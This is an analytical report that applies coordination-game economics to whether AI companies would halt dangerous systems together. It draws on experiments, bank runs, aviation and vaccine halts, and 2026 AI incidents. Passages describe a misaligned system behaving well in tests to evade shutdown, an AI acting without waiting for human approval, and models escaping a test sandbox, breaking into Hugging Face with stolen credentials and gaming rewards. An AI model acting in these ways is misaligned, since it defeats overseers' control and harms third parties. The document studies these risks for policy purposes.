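Companies that hire the same evaluators or copy one another's tests will share some mistakes. Suppose each operator's signal contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The shared error moves every signal by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the operators' signals rank. With c = 1 and a flat prior, the threshold stays at 0.5.

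A shared error makes the operators more likely to all be wrong together. Suppose the true danger is 0.7. If the errors were all independent and had the same total size, about 83 percent of a large group would halt every time. With the shared error, the average is still 83 percent, but there is a 16 percent chance that most operators keep running. If the shared error is −0.3, only 2 percent halt.

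A shared error that overstates the danger can help operators. At a danger level of 0.3, a shared error of +0.3 leads 98 percent of operators to halt, and nearly all of them gain, because a joint halt was already worthwhile. At −0.1, where a halt would be wasteful, a majority of operators halts by mistake in about 1 in 700 cases, but this rises to about 12 percent of cases if the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

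Collecting more reports does little to correct a shared mistake. If each report had an error of 0.2, an authority that combined five independent reports could cut the error to about 0.09. If half of the variance in each report came from a shared error, combining five reports would cut the overall error only to about 0.15, and combining a thousand would leave it at 0.14.

A shared test can act like a public signal even if nobody announces the result. In the earlier example, where the true danger was 0.55, only 6 percent of operators halted when a figure of 0.3 was published. Suppose 0.3 is instead the score on a test that all the operators have run. If each operator thinks the others ran different tests, it treats the score as just one more piece of evidence, and about 77 percent halt. If they all know they have the same score, only 6 percent halt, as with the published figure.

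### Common sources and speed

AI could itself be a source of shared errors. Under Anthropic's policy, AI already searches the company's development logs for problems. If several companies used similar models for this, the models might all miss the same problems.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a similar risk in banking as a global game in which some traders are AI systems and a crisis comes when enough traders pull out. Two of their three mechanisms match results from the halting game. First, the AI traders' more accurate private signals make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Second, the AI traders' similar data and methods act like a public signal, which lets them coordinate on a run without communicating.

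The third mechanism is speed. Suppose that traders who stay pay a cost equal to half of what they would earn if no crisis came. AI traders always get out in time, but humans who try to leave succeed only 60 percent of the time. In a market of humans, a crisis comes when the financial system's strength is below 0.30. This threshold rises to 0.40 if half the traders are AI and to 0.50 if all are. Each fast exit does more damage to those who stay, so everyone has more reason to leave.

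Speed could lead to an earlier halt in the same way. Suppose each attempt to halt independently succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt leaves an operator as well off as if it had kept running. An operator at the threshold expects half of the others to try and a fraction s/2 of all the others to succeed, so the halting threshold is c(1 − s/2). With c = 1, the threshold is 0.7 if 60 percent of attempts succeed and 0.5 if all of them do. Operators are therefore more willing to try to halt when others' attempts are more likely to succeed.

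Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a "wrong-way risk", in which AI is least reliable when the decision matters most. People come to trust it on routine tasks with plenty of past data, but each financial crisis differs from earlier ones. Operators could likewise come to trust a monitor trained on known AI failures, only for it to miss a new kind of failure. The paper's conclusions come from theory rather than from data on crises that AI has caused.

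### Evidence of disputed quality

So far, we have assumed that operators know how accurate their evidence is. In practice, experts may disagree about whether an alarming test result means much. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, considers players who know only that the accuracy of their signals lies within some range and who judge each action by the worst case in that range.

One of the paper's examples, restated for operators, shows how this can prevent a halt. The danger has an even chance of being real. An operator that halts gains 2 if the danger is real and more than two-thirds of operators halt, and loses 1 otherwise. If no operator has any evidence, halting together is an equilibrium and gains each operator 0.5 on average.

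Now suppose each operator has its own test, which is right somewhere between 50 and 100 percent of the time. Nobody halts, whatever the tests show. An operator with a reassuring result fears that its test is perfect and halting would be a waste. If the result is alarming, the operator fears that the tests are useless, so half of the others have had reassuring results and will keep running.

The paper's main example has the same payoffs as the halting game with c = 1. Suppose operators initially expect θ to be either 0.6 or 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the signal above which they halt.

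| Error in each operator's signal | Threshold if they expect 0.6 | Threshold if they expect 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Known to be 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

When everyone knows the evidence is poor, operators rely more on what they expected beforehand, which lowers the threshold in one case and raises it in the other. When the quality of the evidence is disputed, the threshold rises in both cases, because the payoff from continuing is 0 whatever the danger and whatever the others do, so doubt about the evidence can only make halting look worse. According to Ui, data from a two-player laboratory experiment support this result.

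For AI, though, which action has the constant payoff is debatable. The model sets the payoff from continuing at 0 for convenience and measures halting against it. This choice doesn't affect the results when operators know how accurate their evidence is, but it does when they are unsure and plan for the worst. An operator might instead see halting as a predictable loss and continuing as a risk of catastrophe. If halting had the constant payoff, the thresholds in the bottom row would be 0.27 and 0.52, and doubt about the evidence would encourage a halt.

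Ui finds the same contrast in finance. Ambiguous news makes a currency attack less likely, because speculators can safely do nothing, but it makes a debt crisis more likely, because lenders can safely refuse to renew their loans. Disputed evidence will therefore push an AI company toward continuing to operate if it treats its current business as the safe option, and toward shutdown if it treats the off switch as the safe option.

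### Evidence that the system can distort

A rival that shows only its worst test results makes the danger look greater than it is. A misaligned AI system might make the danger look smaller by behaving well during tests so that its operators leave it running. Current evaluations can reveal some misaligned behavior, but they cannot yet show that a capable model has none.

The closest economic model is about dictatorships. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2013) models a regime that falls if enough citizens act against it. Each citizen has a noisy signal of the regime's strength, and the regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger. Citizens know it does this, but they don't know how much.

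In an AI version, many operators run copies of a misaligned system, and a shutdown works only if the share of operators that act is greater than the system's strength, meaning its ability to resist or recover. Each operator acts if it thinks the shutdown has at least an even chance of working. Without distortion, a shutdown works whenever the system's strength is below 0.5, however accurate the evidence is. If the system can shift everyone's evidence at a cost equal to the size of the shift, the paper's equations give these limits:

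| Error in each operator's evidence | Strength below which the shutdown works |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 |

More accurate evidence helps the system survive because it brings the operators' signals close together, so a small shift is enough to change nearly every operator's decision. When signals are spread out, as in the top row, a shift changes too few decisions to be worthwhile.

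Operators can't subtract the distortion, because it depends on the strength they are trying to estimate. A system too weak to survive has no reason to distort the evidence, while stronger ones distort it by different amounts. The operators also have to act separately. Edmond shows that if each further bit of distortion takes more effort than the last, a single decision-maker with nearly perfect evidence could work out the true strength, and the regime would gain nothing by manipulating the evidence. This is a reason to give one body both the evidence and the power to order a shutdown.

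Making the evidence harder to distort also helps. In the version with a constant cost of distortion, doubling that cost exactly offsets the harm from halving the errors. If the errors fall from 0.1 to 0.05 while the cost doubles, the limit stays at 0.27. By contrast, in one of the paper's historical examples, Nazi Germany heavily subsidized radios, which gave people more information from a less reliable source.

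In the model, the regime knows its own strength and chooses the best possible distortion. An AI system might behave well in tests for some other reason, such as a habit it picked up in training. It might then not adjust its behavior so precisely, and operators could allow for the distortion more easily.

### A helpful AI that does not wait

An operator may also have trouble stopping an AI that shares the operator's goals. In the original off-switch game, a standard model from 2017, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The human knows everything relevant and the AI wants what the human wants, so the AI never has a reason to avoid being switched off.

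Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, change one assumption, so that each side knows something the other doesn't. In their main example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has written is the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

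| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The AI therefore sometimes acts without giving the person a chance to stop it, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

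Giving the person more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if the person sees only the first digit, but if the person sees the full number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send a short message beforehand can have the same effect. But if the AI can pass on everything it knows, there is always a best plan in which it waits for the person's decision.

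Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game has only one round. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, so an AI that maximizes those payoffs by avoiding shutdown could still do harm.

An AI that does not wait for permission also affects operators elsewhere, because each must consider whether its rivals' halts will work. If each attempt to halt has an independent one-in-five chance of failing, whatever the cause, the halting threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6 under the formula for unreliable off switches.

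## Do people in experiments and bank runs behave as the models predict?

Every threshold so far, from c/2 for identical operators to the higher one for unreliable off switches, depends on operators reasoning correctly about one another. Nobody can test this on AI companies, but economists have had students play the same kind of game for money, and real bank runs provide evidence of how depositors behave when their own savings are at risk.

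### Thresholds in the laboratory

The standard experiment is *The Theory of Global Games on Test* by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes it in more detail. In Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students took part in 25 sessions of 15 people, some of them twice. They repeatedly chose between option A, which always paid the same amount, and option B, which paid Y points if enough of the 15 chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people B needed. In most sessions, B needed nine people when Y was 44 and five when it was 60. For an AI operator, A corresponds to carrying on, B to halting, and Y to the danger level.

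Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. After every ten decisions, the students learned the true values of Y, how many people had chosen B, and what they had earned.

Nearly all participants used a threshold, choosing A below some value and B above it. Among first-time participants, 92 percent of strategies fitted this rule. The table gives the average thresholds for the most common version of the game. The group would have earned most by choosing B whenever Y was above the safe payment.

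| Safe payment from A | Best threshold for the group | Predicted with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed when all saw Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 66 | 57 | 53 |

With private signals, the theory predicted the threshold almost exactly when the safe payment was 20, but its prediction was nine points too high when the payment was 50. It predicted the direction of changes more reliably. As it predicts, thresholds rose when the safe payment rose, and they fell when B needed fewer people.

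Public information had a smaller effect than the theory allows. When everyone sees Y, choosing A together and choosing B together are both equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76 in the first row, so different groups could have settled on very different thresholds. But thresholds varied about as little from session to session with public information as with private signals. The students who all saw Y were a little more willing to take the risk, coordinated sooner and earned more. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that multiple equilibria in theory are not good evidence that public information makes behavior erratic. This is mildly reassuring for a public body that wants to publish a precise danger figure. However, the students saw the exact value of Y, while the body's estimate would contain errors.

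When all the students saw Y, they chose as if each believed that every other student would choose B with a probability of about two-thirds. Heinemann and colleagues arrived at that number after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data. In the payoff model, an operator that expected two-thirds of the others to halt would halt above c/3 rather than c/2.

This optimism had a limit, because no group settled on a threshold that needed more than 12 of the 15 to choose B. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, the best outcome required every member to cooperate. Pairs often achieved it, but groups of 14 to 16 never did. Group size makes no difference in the basic theory, but these results suggest that a small industry has a better chance of coordinating a halt, and that a halt will be hard to achieve if a single holdout can ruin it.

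### Does better evidence bring people together?

A harder test of the theory is to change the accuracy of the signals. Szkup and Trevino did this in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* with 202 students at New York University. Each student played 50 rounds with the same partner, choosing between a risky option and a safe one that paid nothing. The risky option cost 18 and returned θ if both partners chose it or if θ was at least 100. Otherwise, a player who chose it lost the 18. The students knew that θ would average 50, with a standard deviation of 50.

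Taking the risk together was worthwhile whenever θ was above 18. The theory predicts that players with noisy signals will rely heavily on the favorable average of 50 and take the risk even on low signals. As signals become more accurate, the threshold for taking the risk should rise towards 36, twice the cost.

| Standard error of each signal | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
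| 0 | Several possible | 22 |
| 1 | 35 | 28 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 20 | 19 | 36 |

The students did almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. When they knew θ exactly, more than three-quarters of them set their threshold at 18, the best threshold for the pair. With a small error of 1, their threshold was well below the predicted one, and they earned 35 tokens a round, while the predicted strategy would have earned them 24. With the larger errors, they were far more cautious than predicted.

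To find out why, Szkup and Trevino ran further sessions in which 58 of the students also stated their beliefs. On average the students estimated θ well, but they misjudged their partners. With accurate signals they were too confident that the partner would take the risk, and with noisy signals they were not confident enough. People who are unsure about the facts seem to become unsure about each other too, even when the game gives them no logical reason to.

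This is the most encouraging laboratory result for AI. In the basic model, better private evaluations do not make operators halt together any sooner. But if operators behaved like these students, such evaluations would make them more confident in one another, and they would halt at a lower level of danger. When the error was 10, the students failed to cooperate over a 22-point range in which cooperation was worthwhile. That range shrank to 10 points when the error was 1.

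The students had the same partner throughout, which might have helped them build trust. However, Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient behavior when they ran a check with accurate signals and a new partner every round. They present the result as evidence about the direction of the effect and make no claim about how often larger groups would succeed.

People may also give the wrong weight to different kinds of evidence. In a 2006 experiment by Camille Cornand, participants given both a private and a public signal relied more on the public one, as the theory predicts. But Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that people relied too much on private information when their payoff depended on someone else's choice, though not when they decided alone. Operators with the same bias would respond less to a published danger figure than the publicity multiplier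 implies.

### Learning from being let down

Reaching a single threshold takes a long chain of reasoning, but people in experiments rarely think more than about three steps ahead. *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) uses a game designed to need only four steps. Two players each choose between a safe payment and a gamble that pays 80 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. The safe payment is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, and each player gets only a rough private signal of its value.

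A player whose signal shows that the safe payment is 80 or 90 should take it. A player with the next signal down can work this out and should take the safe payment too, and so on down to the lowest signal. The theory therefore predicts that nobody will gamble, even when the safe payment is 50 and both players could have had 80.

The students reached this outcome, but only after about 30 rounds. Students with the lowest signal gambled a third of the time over all 50 rounds, and 12 percent of the time in the last few. Nothing in the students' written comments suggested that they had followed the four steps. They seem to have stopped gambling because they had tried it and received nothing.

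Cabrales and colleagues checked this explanation with a second version of the game, in which players needed the same confidence in each other to justify gambling but lost less by guessing wrong. When the safe payment was lowest, a player who gambled alone lost 20 instead of 50, and one who played safe while the other gambled missed out on 12 instead of 30. The change should have made no difference if the students had been reasoning their way to the answer, but only four of the eight groups reached the predicted outcome within 50 rounds. Two groups ended up gambling together, and the other two were still divided.

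AI companies will not get 30 attempts at a joint halt, so their first decision may look more like the students' early rounds, when more students were willing to rely on each other. But a company that halted alone and lost customers would become less willing to try again, like a student who took the risk and received nothing.

Experience can also build confidence. In the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, some students began with a safe payment of 50. B was worth choosing only at high values of Y, so they usually had to coordinate only a few people. When the payment fell to 20, these students set their thresholds about five points lower than students who had started at 20. This suggests that companies might find a full halt easier after succeeding together at something smaller, such as a two-week pause in one kind of training.

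### Waiting to see who moves

In most of these experiments, everyone chose at the same moment. Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, also let people wait and see what others did. They recruited 520 students in Pittsburgh and used the same payoffs as Heinemann and colleagues, scaled down to groups of ten. Everyone saw Y. In some sessions the students all chose at once, and in others each game had ten rounds. In the ten-round games, a student could switch to the risky option in any round but could not switch back, and everyone saw after each round how many had switched.

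In theory, players should switch at much lower values of Y when they can see each other's choices. Each early switch leaves fewer for the others to make, so if they reason backward from the last round, all ten should switch immediately whenever Y exceeds the safe payment. With a safe payment of 20, the predicted threshold falls from 42 when everyone chooses simultaneously to 21 when they can watch each other.

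The observed thresholds hardly changed. They averaged 30.2 in sessions where everyone chose at once and 28.5 in sessions with ten rounds. When participants also lost half a point for each round they delayed, the average was 25.8. With a safe payment of 50, the averages were 52.0 and 50.4. None of these differences was statistically significant. Duffy and Ochs conclude that treating such situations as a single simultaneous choice may be a reasonable simplification.

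The result only partly supports the simple halting model. The simultaneous version was a reasonable guide to the version with waiting, but the global-games prediction was too pessimistic about both. The experiment also left out an AI company's main reason to wait, which is what it would lose by going first. Only the final number of people who had switched counted, so a student who went first lost nothing extra while the others decided.

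### Panic and bad news in real runs

Laboratory stakes are small. The students in Szkup and Trevino's experiment earned about $30 each. Real bank runs involve much more money, but it is hard to tell whether people ran because they had bad news about the bank or because they feared that others would run.

Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri's *Understanding Bank Runs* (2012) studies a run on a bank about which there was little bad news. In 2001, after a large cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat collapsed, depositors ran on another bank that had no dealings with it. Using minute-by-minute records of withdrawals, Iyer and Puri found that depositors were more likely to run if people in their social network had run. Deposit insurance made depositors less likely to run but did not stop the run. Depositors who had been with the bank for a long time or had borrowed from it were also less likely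 to run.

A follow-up with Nicholas Ryan, *A Tale of Two Runs* (2016), compares a run at a bank that was in little danger with a later one when the same bank was in real trouble. Staff and borrowers were less likely than other depositors to run in the first case and more likely in the second. The people closest to the bank could apparently tell a false alarm from a real one. An AI company has similar inside knowledge of its own systems but not of its rivals', so it may struggle to tell whether a competitor's sudden halt is a panic.

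Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang studied withdrawals from mutual funds in *Payoff Complementarities and Financial Fragility* (2010). Investors who leave a fund are paid at that day's price, and the cost of selling assets to pay them falls largely on those who stay. This cost is higher if the assets are hard to sell, so investors in such a fund have more reason to leave when others do. Chen and colleagues found that poor performance triggered larger withdrawals from these funds than from funds with easily sold assets, a difference that bad news alone would not explain.

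The pattern disappeared in funds owned mostly by large investors. An investor with a big share of a fund bears much of the damage from its own withdrawal and has fewer other investors to worry about. This fits the prediction that a laboratory with a large share of the AI business lowers the halting threshold, because a large player in either setting has less to fear from what the others do. The fund result supports the prediction only indirectly, since large investors made it easier to stay invested, while AI operators have to coordinate on shutting down.

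### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was much faster than earlier ones. On 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed it. Together, the two sums were more than four-fifths of its deposits.

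About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies whose owners and investors talked to one another. The bank meant its 8 March announcement to show that it was dealing with its losses, but every customer also learned of the problem at the same moment, and each knew that the others had heard.

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), by Anthony Cookson and colleagues, found that a bank's shares fell further during the March 2023 crisis if people had discussed the bank more on Twitter beforehand, even after allowing for its losses and uninsured deposits. Share prices are only indirect evidence of what depositors did. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), by Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner, used payment records instead and identified 22 banks that suffered runs that month, only two of which failed. These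 banks tended to have weak finances, but many equally weak banks had no run. The banks with runs were also more likely to have publicly traded shares, which Cipriani and colleagues take as a sign that depositors were coordinating on public information.

Large depositors drove those runs, whereas large investors calmed the mutual funds. The difference may be how much of the institution each one held. Silicon Valley Bank's ten biggest accounts held $13.3 billion in total, an average of less than 1 percent of its deposits each, and none of these customers could steady the bank by staying. A leading AI company is more like the dominant investor in a fund, because its decision changes the situation for everyone else.

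The speed of the run is a poor guide to how quickly companies would halt AI systems. A depositor could move money by phone in minutes and lost almost nothing by leaving a sound bank, so had little reason to wait for better evidence. Switching off a major AI system is costly even when it turns out to be the right decision, and a company would probably want to check a rival's claims before shutting down its own system.

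### Learning machines in the same game

If companies rely on AI to advise them or act for them, the AI's behavior matters too. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, put two AI traders into Szkup and Trevino's game and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. The traders used Q-learning, a simple method in which each trader keeps a running estimate of what each action earns at each level of its signal. A trader usually chooses the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as it gains experience.

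With signal errors of 1, 10 and 20, the traders' thresholds were about 36, 34 and 27. They fell as the signals became noisier, as the theory predicts but unlike the students' thresholds. The traders were therefore more cautious than the students when signals were accurate (the students' threshold was 28) and bolder when signals were noisy.

In another test, θ stayed fixed until the traders had learned what each action earned. They nearly always took the risk together when θ was clearly above 36 and rarely did so when it was below, so they failed to cooperate in most of the cases where students with exact information had. Yang notes that people do not always coordinate on the risky action either. In an experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023), participants who knew the payoffs did so only 12 percent of the time.

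Public signals also affected the machines differently from people. The students in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment became more willing to take the risk when they all saw the same number. When Yang replaced the machine traders' private signals with a shared one that had an error of 20, their threshold rose from 27 to 32. The traders had no information that the signal was shared, so sharing it could not lead them to count on each other more.

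These numbers depend heavily on how the traders learn. When Yang made them adjust ten times as fast to each new result, the three thresholds rose to 42, 51 and 63, and noisier signals made the traders more cautious, as with the students. The language models that AI companies use might behave quite differently, because unlike Q-learning traders they can start with knowledge of the game and reason about another player. A company therefore should not assume that an automated adviser will respond to a warning as its managers would, or as a rival's adviser would.

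### A few companies that are not alike

Unlike these students, the people who would decide on an AI halt are experts, can talk to one another, answer to boards and governments, and may face the decision only once. The laboratory thresholds are therefore no guide to the exact level of danger at which companies would halt. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. People took the risk more readily when it cost less or needed fewer partners, and the mutual-fund investors, who had real money at stake, also responded to what the others' choices could cost them.

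AI companies differ from one another, whereas the players in the experiments above all faced the same payoffs. In such symmetric games, the full theory makes the same prediction as a simple rule in which each player treats every share of the others as equally likely to join. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games with unequal players, where the two predictions differ, and found that the simple rule predicted people's choices better.

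To see why this matters for a halt, suppose that one operator loses 1 by halting alone and the other loses 2. With very accurate signals, the full theory predicts that both halt once θ is above about 0.67. The operator with more to lose is more willing to halt because it knows that its rival has less to lose, while the other is a little less willing because it knows that its rival has more to lose. If each operator instead treats the other's choice as a coin toss, the first halts when θ is above 0.5 and the second only when θ is above 1.

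At a danger level of 0.8, the full theory predicts that both operators halt and gain 0.8 each. Under the simple rule, the less exposed operator halts alone and loses 0.2, while the more exposed one keeps running, although it would have gained by halting too. To avoid this, the more exposed operator would have to know how little its rival stood to lose and work out from that what the rival would do. If the less exposed operator publicly committed to halting above a stated danger level, the other would not need to work this out, provided it believed the commitment.

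## How have real collective halts unfolded?

National authorities grounded an airliner in March 2019 and suspended a vaccine in March 2021. Each time they acted within days of one another, although none had committed to act if the others did. In 2026 the leading AI companies had a series of incidents, pauses and public appeals that at times looked like the start of a similar halt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

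On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent pilots a warning, and airlines everywhere kept flying the model. That December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of this estimate only a year later, at a US House committee hearing.

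A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off on Sunday 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators then acted in this order:

| Date | Who stopped the plane flying | Main evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia | Two new planes of the same model lost soon after take-off |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, Germany, France, then the EU's aviation agency | Much the same |
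| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Satellite tracking that resembled the first crash and, for the US, evidence from the wreckage |

The FAA told other regulators on 11 March that the plane was airworthy. On the evening of 12 March it said it saw no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had sent it data to justify one. Britain's regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder.

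Little new evidence about the cause appeared between China's order and Europe's, so something else may have moved the later regulators, and fear of blame is a likely candidate. A regulator that grounds a safe plane alone looks foolish, but once most others have grounded it, a holdout would take nearly all the blame for a third crash. Grounding therefore becomes more attractive as more regulators do it, as in the payoff model. But the sequence could also be explained by a common shock, if each regulator responded independently to the second crash and some decided a day faster than others.

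The FAA had certified the plane and knew more about it than any foreign regulator. In the model with one large player, a well-informed leader that publicly carries on makes the others much less willing to halt. Foreign regulators halted anyway, perhaps because they no longer trusted the FAA's judgment or thought it had too much to lose by admitting a mistake. Canada's transport minister said the satellite data was not conclusive but that the similarities had crossed a threshold. The United States followed within hours.

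The regulators had halted flights within three days, but their restarts were spread over more than two years. The FAA cleared the plane in November 2020 and the EU agency in January 2021, while Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Once the regulators had time to study the repairs, their judgments or their interests differed.

These regulators weren't competing for customers, and each could tell whether the others had really stopped, because anyone can see whether a plane is flying. Airlines and Boeing bore most of the cost. We can therefore learn little from this case about whether a company would halt its own product while competitors watched.

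### The AstraZeneca vaccine, March 2021

The suspensions of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine began on 7 March 2021, when Austria stopped using one batch after one recipient died of blood clots and another fell ill. Denmark suspended all use of the vaccine on 11 March, and Norway and Iceland followed that day. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews medicines for the EU, had by then counted 30 reports of clots among almost five million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without the vaccine.

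Better evidence soon came from a few countries. Norway reported unusual clots combined with low platelet counts in younger people, and Ireland and the Netherlands suspended the vaccine on 14 March. Germany suspended it on 15 March, after its vaccine regulator found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it expected about one. France, Italy and Spain announced suspensions within hours.

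The head of Italy's medicines agency, Nicola Magrini, told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that the choice was political, and that Italy had stopped because several European countries, including Germany and France, had done so. This is unusually direct evidence that one actor's halt can cause another's, but it doesn't quite establish how. A government might follow Germany because it takes Germany's decision as evidence about the vaccine, or because it fears being the one that carried on.

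Blame alone can produce a halt that nobody wants. Suppose a country that suspends the vaccine loses 1 point from reduced protection, plus another 1 if no other country suspends. A country that continues loses 4 points from blame if all the others suspend. If the loss from suspending alone falls steadily to zero as more countries suspend, and the blame for continuing rises steadily from zero, a country prefers to suspend once more than 40 percent of the others have. If all suspend, each is 1 point worse off than if all had continued.

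Several governments never joined. Britain, Belgium and Poland kept vaccinating, so the pressure to follow was strong but not overwhelming.

On 18 March the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that it did not raise the overall risk of clots, but the agency could not rule out a link to rare kinds of clot. It had found 25 such cases among about 20 million vaccinated people in Britain and the European Economic Area. Among people under 50, it counted 12 cases of clots in the brain's veins, when it would have expected between one and two. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day.

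The review worked much like a public signal in the models, because every government heard the same conclusion at the same time and could expect the others to use it as a reason to restart. Denmark and Norway still kept their suspensions and later dropped the vaccine. Both had their own cases to consider, and with relatively few infections at the time, they had less to lose by waiting.

This was only partly a false alarm. The first reports, about clots in general, were misleading, but later reports of unusual clots were right, and in April the EMA listed these clots as a very rare side effect. Several countries then restricted the vaccine to older people, for whom the balance of risks was better. A four-day halt followed by a narrower restart may have been a reasonable way to find this out, but in YouGov polls the share of Germans who thought the vaccine unsafe rose from 40 percent in late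 February to 55 percent after the suspension.

As with the airliner, no country gained an advantage by continuing while its neighbors stopped. Governments also had a central body that could pool their case reports within days, and most of them accepted its judgment. AI companies have no such body.

### The break-in and the first pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. This happened days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own test, so the victim had clear evidence of the danger before the operator did.

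OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems after a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup gave them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.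 Anthropic disclosed these pauses only on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, between the two companies' disclosures, and both companies endorsed it within hours. It did not call for any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

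OpenAI then had a second warning on 7 August, when it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that level. Eleven days later, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Work on customer products continued throughout. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

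OpenAI's rival Anthropic paused some of its training at about the same time as OpenAI, but attributed its pauses to incidents involving its own models. OpenAI seems to have influenced Anthropic by disclosing its problems, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for similar ones, rather than by halting. There is no public record of a comparable pause at Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

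The public record may be incomplete because companies can halt internal work without anyone outside noticing. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after the model learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Rivals could read about both halts in August, but a halt cannot reassure competitors or give them a reason to follow until they know about it.

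### Nine hours in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 6 September, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause" in response to such warnings.

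Coxon's resignation made it harder for anyone in the industry to believe that concern was confined to a few people or one company, although none of this was new evidence in the way a test result would be.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September 2026. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but added that progress would "still seem fast". An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on behalf of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction at 7 p.m.

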